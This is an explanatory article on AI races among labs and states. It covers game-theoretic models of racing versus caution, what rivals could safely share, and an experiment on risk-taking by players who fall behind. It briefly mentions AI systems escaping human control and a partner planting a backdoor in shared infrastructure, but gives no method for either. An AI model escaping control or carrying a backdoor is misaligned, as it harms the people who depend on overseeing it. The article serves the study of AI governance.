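# Competition and cooperation among AI labs, researchers and countries

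## Who competes in AI, and what could rivals share?

Companies, researchers and governments compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or at least to have them first. They also share some interests. None of them gains when an accident turns the public against the whole industry, and a system that escaped human control would hurt them all, including whoever was ahead. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The three companies continued to compete. Competition is called an AI race when the reward for being first is large enough to tempt each developer to spend less time on precautions.

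### Labs, researchers and countries

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The best known in late 2026 are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI leaders in 2021; and Google DeepMind, the part of Google that makes Gemini. Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceX and Chinese companies such as Alibaba also spend heavily on AI.

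Labs compete for customers and investors' money, and they need a lot of both because training is so expensive. Anthropic raised $107 billion around its stock market debut in late 2026, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). It took in $17 billion in the third quarter, against OpenAI's $10 billion, and receives 55% of what businesses spend on building language models into their own software. Pejic's conclusion that only Anthropic and Google are still in contention looks premature, since Pejic also reports that ChatGPT still leads among consumers and that OpenAI's revenue is growing by about half each quarter. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, raised $86 billion in June, and an analyst quoted in Boston 25 News' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* describes the companies as "burning through cash to win the AI race".

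The first company to release a system can gain reputation, data, hardware, talent, and customers who find it costly to switch later, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). The paper describes a contest in which the winner takes more, though not necessarily everything, and each company values first place above second, and second above third.

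Researchers also compete for credit, which goes mostly to whoever publishes a discovery first, and for jobs at labs with plenty of computing power. Labs also compete to hire them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered Anthropic staff $100 million, according to Exame's *CEO da Anthropic diz que funcionários permanecem na empresa por 'missão'* (2026), but only two went straight to Meta. Ruoming Pang, who had developed some of Apple's main AI products, moved to Meta and then to OpenAI. Every researcher who moves takes some knowledge to the new company, even if the old one would like to keep it secret.

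Competition for staff can also encourage precautions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks recruits who chose the company because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice, though this is an executive's account of his own company. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* also reports the view of Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who lists nine recent actions by Anthropic that he thinks undermined its safety commitments.

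Governments compete for economic and military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, collect American examples. The US government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every kind of mental work. Those who want to win this race hold that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, and that an authoritarian state could use it to make its rule permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough, because rivals can steal or imitate a leading model. They also argued in 2025 that countries were not yet truly racing, because governments were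 investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries.

The rivalries among labs, researchers and countries do not fully match. OpenAI has argued against some US regulation, for instance on copyrighted material, saying it would set the country back in its competition with China. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. Their governments, however, opened a dedicated dialogue on AI only in 2024.

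### What rivals can share

Companies can cooperate on precautions and still compete on everything else. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out what labs could exchange or do jointly, and Bucknall and colleagues examine what might go wrong when hostile states do safety research together. Their work suggests a rough order, starting with what helps a competitor least:

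1. Incident reports, which describe accidents and near misses. The reader learns what to avoid. The lab that reports mainly risks embarrassment or a lawsuit.
2. Threat information, about who is attacking or misusing models and how. An attacker shut out of one lab can try the next, so a warning costs the sender little. Six large American companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members have a voluntary agreement to exchange information; few details of how it works are public.
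3. Safety methods, meaning techniques that make a model behave as its developer intends, and good practice in applying them. These save a rival work.
4. Test results, on what a model can do and where it fails. A rival can see from them how far ahead or behind it is, and a difficult test gives it something to aim for.
5. Access to models for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this on each other's models in 2025. The danger for the lab that opens its model is distillation, in which someone trains another model on its outputs and so copies part of its ability.
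6. Research findings about how to make models more capable, which is the thing labs chiefly compete on.
7. Model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has these, along with enough chips and skill, can run and modify the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish theirs, and the result is an open-weight model.

Some safety information is risky to share. An incident report that explains exactly how someone broke through a model's safeguards may be more useful to an attacker than many research papers, and a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks can expose details of a country's networks. Labs can also cooperate without handing anything over, by pooling computing power for safety work, writing common standards, or agreeing to pause if a model crosses some threshold of danger.

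Bucknall and colleagues judge two kinds of joint work to be the least risky for states. One is research on ways to verify claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The other is writing shared protocols, which mostly set down what everyone already knows. Shared infrastructure and joint testing worry them more, since a partner could plant a backdoor or learn techniques for getting more out of a model. They also cite a precedent for one-sided sharing from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation. American officials could explain the device without revealing anything important about the weapons themselves.

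AI has few devices like that, because safety knowledge and capability knowledge overlap. Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the model less likely to produce harmful text but also more helpful, so it sells better. Testers also tell models to "think step by step" to find out the most they can do, which testers need to know before they can call a model safe. The same instruction improves performance on many ordinary tasks, and developers have built it into products.

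Safety is also hard to measure separately from capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on common safety tests with their general ability, and found that more capable models scored higher on many, but not all, of the tests. A lab could therefore report progress on safety after only training a bigger model. The correlation does not show that every safety technique raises capability. Still, sharing a safety method may help a rival build a better product, and a lab that would prefer not to share can use that risk as a respectable excuse.

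### Two games

Whether rivals take care depends on what each expects to gain and lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, simplifies the problem to a small table. Suppose two labs each choose whether to use their time, money and computing power to prevent harm ("careful") or to move faster ("fast"). The numbers show how good each outcome is for each lab, all things considered, with lab A's payoff first.

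In the prisoner's dilemma, with the numbers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the case for racing, the table looks like this:

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A is fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast is therefore better for A whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

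The other game is the stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, and a hare runs past that either could catch alone; *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) traces the story to Rousseau. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, has this form. With their numbers, for two labs:

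| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab A is fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each lab does best by matching its rival. It gets 10 rather than 2 by being careful when its rival is careful, and 1 rather than 0 by being fast when its rival is fast. Two outcomes are therefore stable, meaning that neither lab gains by changing its choice alone: both careful, or both fast. Each lab would much prefer that both be careful, but might choose to be fast if it doubts that the other will be careful.

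Askell and colleagues give a formula for how much doubt is too much. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will be careful. Write *a* for A's payoff when both are careful, *b* when only A is careful, *c* when only A is fast, and *d* when both are fast. Then A should be careful if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

With the stag hunt numbers above, this holds when *p* is greater than 1/9, so a lab that thinks there is even a one-in-five chance its rival will be careful should be careful itself. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, *p* would have to be greater than 2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, no amount of trust in the rival would make being careful the better choice.

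The right policy therefore depends on which game the labs are playing. In a stag hunt, information can be enough to get them to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman point out that inspections work without changing the payoffs, because neither side wants to cheat a partner who is keeping to the agreement. For the same reason, inspections don't have to be perfect. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab will go fast even if it knows for certain that its rival is careful, so somebody has to change the payoffs by fining the lab that cuts corners, making it pay for the damage, or reducing what it can win by getting ahead alone.

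Cooperating in a stag hunt is not always easy, though. In the version in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, a hunter who waits for the stag alone loses 10. By the same formula, hunting the stag is then worthwhile only if the probability that the other hunter will do so too is above 11/12. Katzke and Futerman's optimism about imperfect inspections depends a lot on their assumption that a side that is careful alone loses little.

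Most of the disagreement over whether AI rivals can cooperate is about the payoffs for racing and restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise those of the prisoner's dilemma. They cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a mutual race raises the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the strict sense. With their revised numbers, racing does as well as restraint against a careful rival and better against a racing one, so any doubt about the rival still favours racing. Trust can help only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3. They warn against reading much into the exact figures, and their argument then relies on cooperation and deterrence to keep the other side from racing.

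Formal models suggest that the same rivals could face either game, depending on the danger. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a race is the only stable outcome for two states that have nearly equal abilities and fear each other's victory more than a loss of control. If losing control would be worse, the game becomes a stag hunt; if it would be worse still, each state prefers to stop whatever the other does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written after lab leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern for two profit-seeking firms. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, pacing is also stable, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. When the danger is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. Nobody knows how high the danger is, and Roussel and colleagues note that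 states act on the danger they perceive.

Two labs with two choices is a simplification. Real labs can be careful to different degrees, may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping its word, and deal with each other repeatedly. Repeated dealings help cooperation, because a lab that expects more of them has a reason to build trust early and to fear retaliation.

The tables also leave out everyone except the labs. Harm that someone's choice does to other people is called an externality. When a car's brakes fail, for example, a pedestrian may be hurt as well as the driver who bought the car. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm because they don't bear all of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and the two economists note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took the public's losses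 into account.

Payoffs and trust depend partly on how people see their situation. A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave, which they uphold mostly through approval and disapproval. Framing means describing the same choice in different words, or as a different kind of situation, which may change what people choose. Calling AI competition a "race" is one example. A common identity is membership in a larger group, such as a profession or humanity, that includes people from rival groups. Engineers at competing labs share one when they think of themselves first as engineers.

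## Why would rivalry lead a lab to take fewer precautions?

How many precautions a lab gives up to get ahead depends on how close its rivals are and how much it would mind losing to them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this into a model that can be worked through by hand, and several later models build on it.

### A leader and a close rival

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

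Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A lab that would lose all its customers to the winner has a high *e* even if the two labs' staff are friends.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. The team behind can win only by making up the difference, so its own safety level has to be just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to it, because that is its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the team behind. It therefore undercuts the leader if

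*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. A leader who goes above *D*/*e* loses the race, and one who goes below it takes extra risks for nothing. The leader settles at

*s* = *D*/*e*

or at 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

Suppose *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff is then just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it stays behind. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the rival's expected payoff is 0.2 either way, so it has no reason to undercut. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. With *e* = 1, the leader has to go down to 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety without being undercut.

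The leader wins in all of these cases. With *e* = 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the rival's is 0.2. If both had chosen complete safety, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5, so the rivalry lowers each team's expected payoff by 60%. But a promise alone would not keep both teams safe, because the rival could beat a completely safe leader by choosing a safety level just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to just under 0.8.

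*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also calculates the safety level of the team that is behind. It is (1 − *e*) times the leader's, or 0.2 in the example with *e* = 0.5. The two teams then have the same score, so the leader would lose if it took any more precautions.

### More rivals, and more information about them

To find the average danger of such races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and an upper limit, *μ*. When *μ* is high, differences in capability are large compared with what teams can gain by skimping on safety, and the danger is lower.

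More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer together. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best two is *μ*/(*n* + 1). If *μ* and *e* are both 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average gap from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the probability of disaster from 67% to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge.

As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. A strong team then expects to win even if it takes precautions, so it takes them, while a weak team takes fewer to improve its chances. With many teams, a weak one is unlikely to come first. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the formula gives a 3% probability of disaster for two teams and about 1% for five.

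What the teams know about one another matters too. For two teams, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about either side's capability. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether skimping on precautions would decide whether it wins, so it has less reason to take the risk. If both teams know they are nearly level, each has a strong reason to cut corners. But knowledge can also ease the competition, since a team that sees it is far behind may give up trying to win. For this reason, the second column shows less danger when teams know both capabilities than when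 they know only their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the balance depends on how much a small lead is worth. In their version, a higher score improves a state's odds without guaranteeing victory. State *i*, with score *k*ᵢ, beats state *j* with probability

exp(*m* *k*ᵢ) / [exp(*m* *k*ᵢ) + exp(*m* *k*ⱼ)]

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the original model. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is high. In the main example, with *e* = 0.9, the two are equally dangerous at about *m* = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65% of the time. At lower values of *m*, public knowledge is safer.

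The paper illustrates the model with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The United States believed it was behind and could not check, so it quickly built up its own. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed everyone that the race was close, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

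These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. The three authors chose them as illustrations, and they mostly show that states sped up, not that they took fewer precautions. The wartime atomic bomb project is more relevant. American scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. As the estimates improved, the scientists became secretive and the government spent heavily. It went ahead with the first test even though some physicists still worried, despite reassuring calculations, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same pattern, the danger will grow as the route to more powerful systems becomes clearer.

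It is hard to say in general whether publishing test results makes a race between labs safer. It probably does if customers can easily switch to whichever model is better next year. It may not if a lead of a few weeks is enough to settle the race, which could happen if recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, lets a leader pull away. These models of racing also let each team choose only once. When rivals can watch and respond to one another for years, information can also reveal whether a competitor has really stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that firms that can't easily see this may each hold out in the hope that the other gives up first.

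### Racing towards a prize nobody should want

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe. In the model, dividing a fixed industry budget among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

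When few firms are racing, a firm can expect the benefit of reaching AGI to outweigh the danger. Beyond a critical number of firms, the danger outweighs the benefit, yet firms still race. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm just as much if it stayed out, so it might as well join and hope to win. Tan likewise finds in *The Suicide Region* that a disaster shared by everyone does not deter two countries from racing. The argument is strongest for a firm that adds little to the danger, and weaker for one whose entry makes the others hurry.

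Firms with more computing power or money always reach AGI sooner, but the effect on risk also depends on the critical number. When there are fewer firms than that, they put enough of the extra resources into safety that the risk falls, and when there are more, it rises. Restricting access to chips could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a case for fewer competitors with more resources each, and for a cautious public project that would encourage private firms to slow down.

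Their model may also explain why some companies warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep building AI. A rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to keep up. But incumbents could also want rules that protect their profits. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of the 2026 calls for a slowdown have warned of this.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much slower labs would go if a common rule bound them all. It covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three labs each choose a constant share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If they avoid one, a single lab wins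 commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning, but a lab a year ahead of two equally matched rivals still has only a 55% chance.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
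| A common rule sets the share | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Delay reduces the danger because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe might strike, added up over the whole period. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the total by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for waiting longer for their profits. A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, since the rest falls on the other two labs, so it wants a reduction three times as large, 0.0075. It also wants a further 0.075 because a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the prize. A racing lab therefore waits only if a month's delay reduces the hazard by about 0.083, 33 times as much as the common rule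 requires.

The prize's share of the difference in risk depends on which of the two causes is removed first. If the prize is removed first, so that speed no longer affects who wins, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to its level under the common rule. If each lab first counts all the hazard from its own research, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The prize's share averages 65% across the two orders. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates gives more weight to every gain from speed, including the prize.

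These figures come from a calibrated model, meaning one whose numbers Gan set to match chosen targets, and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% on capability research. Only the comparison with the common rule is a result. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 4%, and the prize's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If racing carries less than about a 12% risk, no contest strength makes labs choose to spend 50% on capability research. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, though Gan points out that the risk should be higher in a fast takeoff than in general.

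The 69-month figure is also somewhat doubtful, because labs would have to almost stop capability research for nearly six years. If the common rule can delay the end of the period by at most a year, the lowest it can make the probability of catastrophe is 47%. That is still much lower than 75%, and is perhaps a better guide to what a real rule could achieve.

Gan also tests a rule that requires each lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety. Racing labs then put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. Gan concludes that the safety audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, may reduce the danger but will not slow the race without a limit on speed.

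The labs in Gan's calculation lose nothing by abandoning their customers, because the payoff excludes revenue from serving them. Real labs would lose that revenue, so they would probably offset less of the required safety spending than Gan's labs do.

Restraint by one lab also achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe is 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals would follow a firm that credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and when the prize is small enough, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

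If every lab open-sourced its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also make every other lab's models more capable and so affect the hazard from the whole industry. A lab that weighs the danger to itself would then take that whole effect into account. Labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule, even without being told to.

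Gan calls this an ideal case. Labs would have to publish immediately and keep nothing back, and foreign rivals could read the findings too. The model also assumes that the commercial prize stays the same size, although a company that gave away all its discoveries might have less to sell. The only danger it includes is labs losing control of their own AI models, so it leaves out criminals or others who might misuse what the labs publish. The result gives a reason to think that secrecy speeds up racing, but it is only weak support for releasing dangerous models.

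### When the assumptions fail

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the lab with even the slightest lead wins everything, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. The blog post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* looks at races in which extra effort only improves the odds. In these races, a lab benefits from cutting safety if the percentage rise in its chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of value it would lose if its rival won instead, exceeds the percentage fall in its chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose a cut lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to 76%, a fall of 5%, and raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, a rise of 4%. If a rival's victory is half as good as the lab's own, the gain is 2%, which is less than the 5% fall, so the cut is a mistake. If the same cut raised the chance of winning to 60%, a rise of 20%, the gain would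 be 10%, and the lab would make the cut.

Making victory less valuable has a similar effect. In Gan's model, making the contest half as sensitive to speed lowers capability research from 50% to 8% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause stable at lower levels of danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concludes that when two states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Labs could also reduce the stakes by promising to share exceptionally large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model and finds that firms often have more reason to commit to it once they know each other's capabilities.

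Removing the single winner only partly solves the problem. In Gan's model, labs still go faster than a common rule would allow, because each ignores the harm it does to the others. The original model's assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is also too optimistic. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow the loser's tests to cause one too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

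All these models also assume that safety slows a lab down. Suppose that each unit of safety reduces speed by *k* units instead of one. The team behind then has to give up *D*/*k* units of safety to overtake, and the leader's safety level becomes *D*/(*k* × *e*). With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses 0.2 when *k* = 1, 0.4 when *k* = 1/2, and complete safety when *k* = 1/5. Competition gives labs no reason to skip a precaution that doesn't slow them down, or one that improves the product, as training on people's ratings often does. But making safety easier to achieve can also lead labs to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept their pace. Instead they speed up, and it falls only to 66%.

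In these models, everyone knows how dangerous the technology is. Real labs and governments disagree widely, and the effect depends on what they are unsure about. Roussel and colleagues find that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can help, because states have less reason to race for something that may not exist, so a pause is rational in more circumstances. Disagreement about the danger is worse. The lab that most underestimates it will take the fewest precautions, which makes it faster and more likely to finish first. The winner is therefore likely to be less careful than the labs' average opinion would suggest.

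Finally, nobody in these models punishes the lab that causes an accident. Suppose that customers or courts take a further *L* from a winner whose system fails. Overtaking with few precautions is now less attractive, and in the two-team race the leader's safety level becomes

*s* = (*D* + *L* + *D* × *L*) / (*e* + *L*)

or 1 if this is greater than 1. With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, a penalty of 0.5 raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.53. This works only if people can tell which lab was at fault, and if the accident leaves customers and courts to punish it. The case that rivalry makes labs careless is therefore weaker for a faulty product than for a catastrophe that ruins everyone.

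Labs in all these models calculate their best response to the danger, but people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' unsafe choices depended on who was ahead rather than on how large the risk was.

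## Do people take more risks when they fall behind in a race?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had 340 people play a small AI race game for money. The results only partly support the title. Players responded mostly to what their rival had just done, and the evidence that falling behind made them take more risks is weak.

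### The race

The two researchers recruited players online, matched them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The round also earns them points, each worth two pence (player A's points first):

| | Player B chooses Safe | Player B chooses Unsafe |
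|---|---|---|
| **Player A chooses Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Player A chooses Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there is a 20% chance that it ends. The player who has gone furthest wins 100 points, or each player gets 50 if they tie. Only a player who wins or ties can then suffer a setback, which means losing everything they earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

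Here is a race that ends after five rounds, with running totals:

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A's steps | B's steps | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 6 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 8.4 |

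B wins by half a step. B chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so if the maximum risk is 60%, B has a 36% chance of losing everything and a 64% chance of keeping 108.4 points. A keeps 6.6 points for certain.

If A had chosen Unsafe in the last round, the two would have tied, and A would have had a 64% chance of keeping 58 points, which is worth 37 points on average. A player who is half a step behind therefore has a good reason to choose Unsafe. So does a player who is too far behind to win, because Unsafe earns more points in every round and carries no penalty for losers. If people who trail in this game take more risks, that may just be good strategy.

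Whether it pays for both players to be careful depends on the maximum risk. These are the average totals for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the rival, as in a stag hunt. But players can change their choice from round to round, and a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that move brings a setback risk of less than 7%.

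### What the players did

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that players would choose Unsafe less often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that players' general appetite for risk would affect their choices. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels. The researchers measured appetite for risk by having each player first pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The gamble players picked did not predict how they played the race.

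The researchers added the 10% version later, and people who played it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% version is statistically significant in a direct comparison. However, 69% of players in the 10% version were South African, against 23% in the 60% version. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, and that allow for paired players influencing each other.

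The other findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for patterns after their predictions had failed. Their regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round on.

The rival's last move was the most robust predictor of a player's choice. In a simple regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. Even this result is uncertain, because the effect is smaller and narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057) in the type of regression that the researchers preregistered, which lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play. Some of the apparent copying may therefore be a lasting difference between aggressive pairs and cautious ones.

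The effect of race position is weaker. The researchers report two full versions of the regression. In the version that accounts for each player's first choice, being a step further ahead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, which is barely significant (*p* = 0.048). In the other, it lowers them by about a fifth, which is not significant (*p* = 0.113). Both figures apply only when both players have just chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and players who are further ahead are more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler regression that averages over these situations, leaders took slightly more risks, if anything.

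The rules also make it hard to tell how falling behind affects players. Both companies move at least one step every round, and only an Unsafe choice adds an extra half step, so the player in front is always the one who has chosen Unsafe more often. Comparing leaders with trailers therefore partly means comparing bold people with cautious ones. A better test would give one player a head start. Kassab and Xie (2025) did this in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* by varying players' starting positions in a race to invent something.

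*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Han, 2026), a second analysis of the data, also gives more weight to the rival's behaviour. It used several facts about each decision to predict the next one, and the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the total influence on the predictions. It also sorted the players into four rough types. Half started aggressively and tended to respond to a rival in kind, 39% started cautiously, and fewer than 6% belonged to a type that mainly tried to catch up. These shares are approximate because the boundaries between the types are blurred.

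### Copying as a strategy

Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model to explain why people might copy a rival. Players in the model tend to adopt whichever of four strategies earn the most: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When imitation is strong, the most common strategy is always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that starts with Unsafe at 60%, and the copier that starts with Safe at 90%.

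The last result occurs because a copier that starts with Safe stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival for the rest of the race. It never wins, so it never faces a setback, which is better than winning when the risk is high enough. A lab might also be glad to come second if the winner's accident would hurt only the winner, but not if it would hurt everyone.

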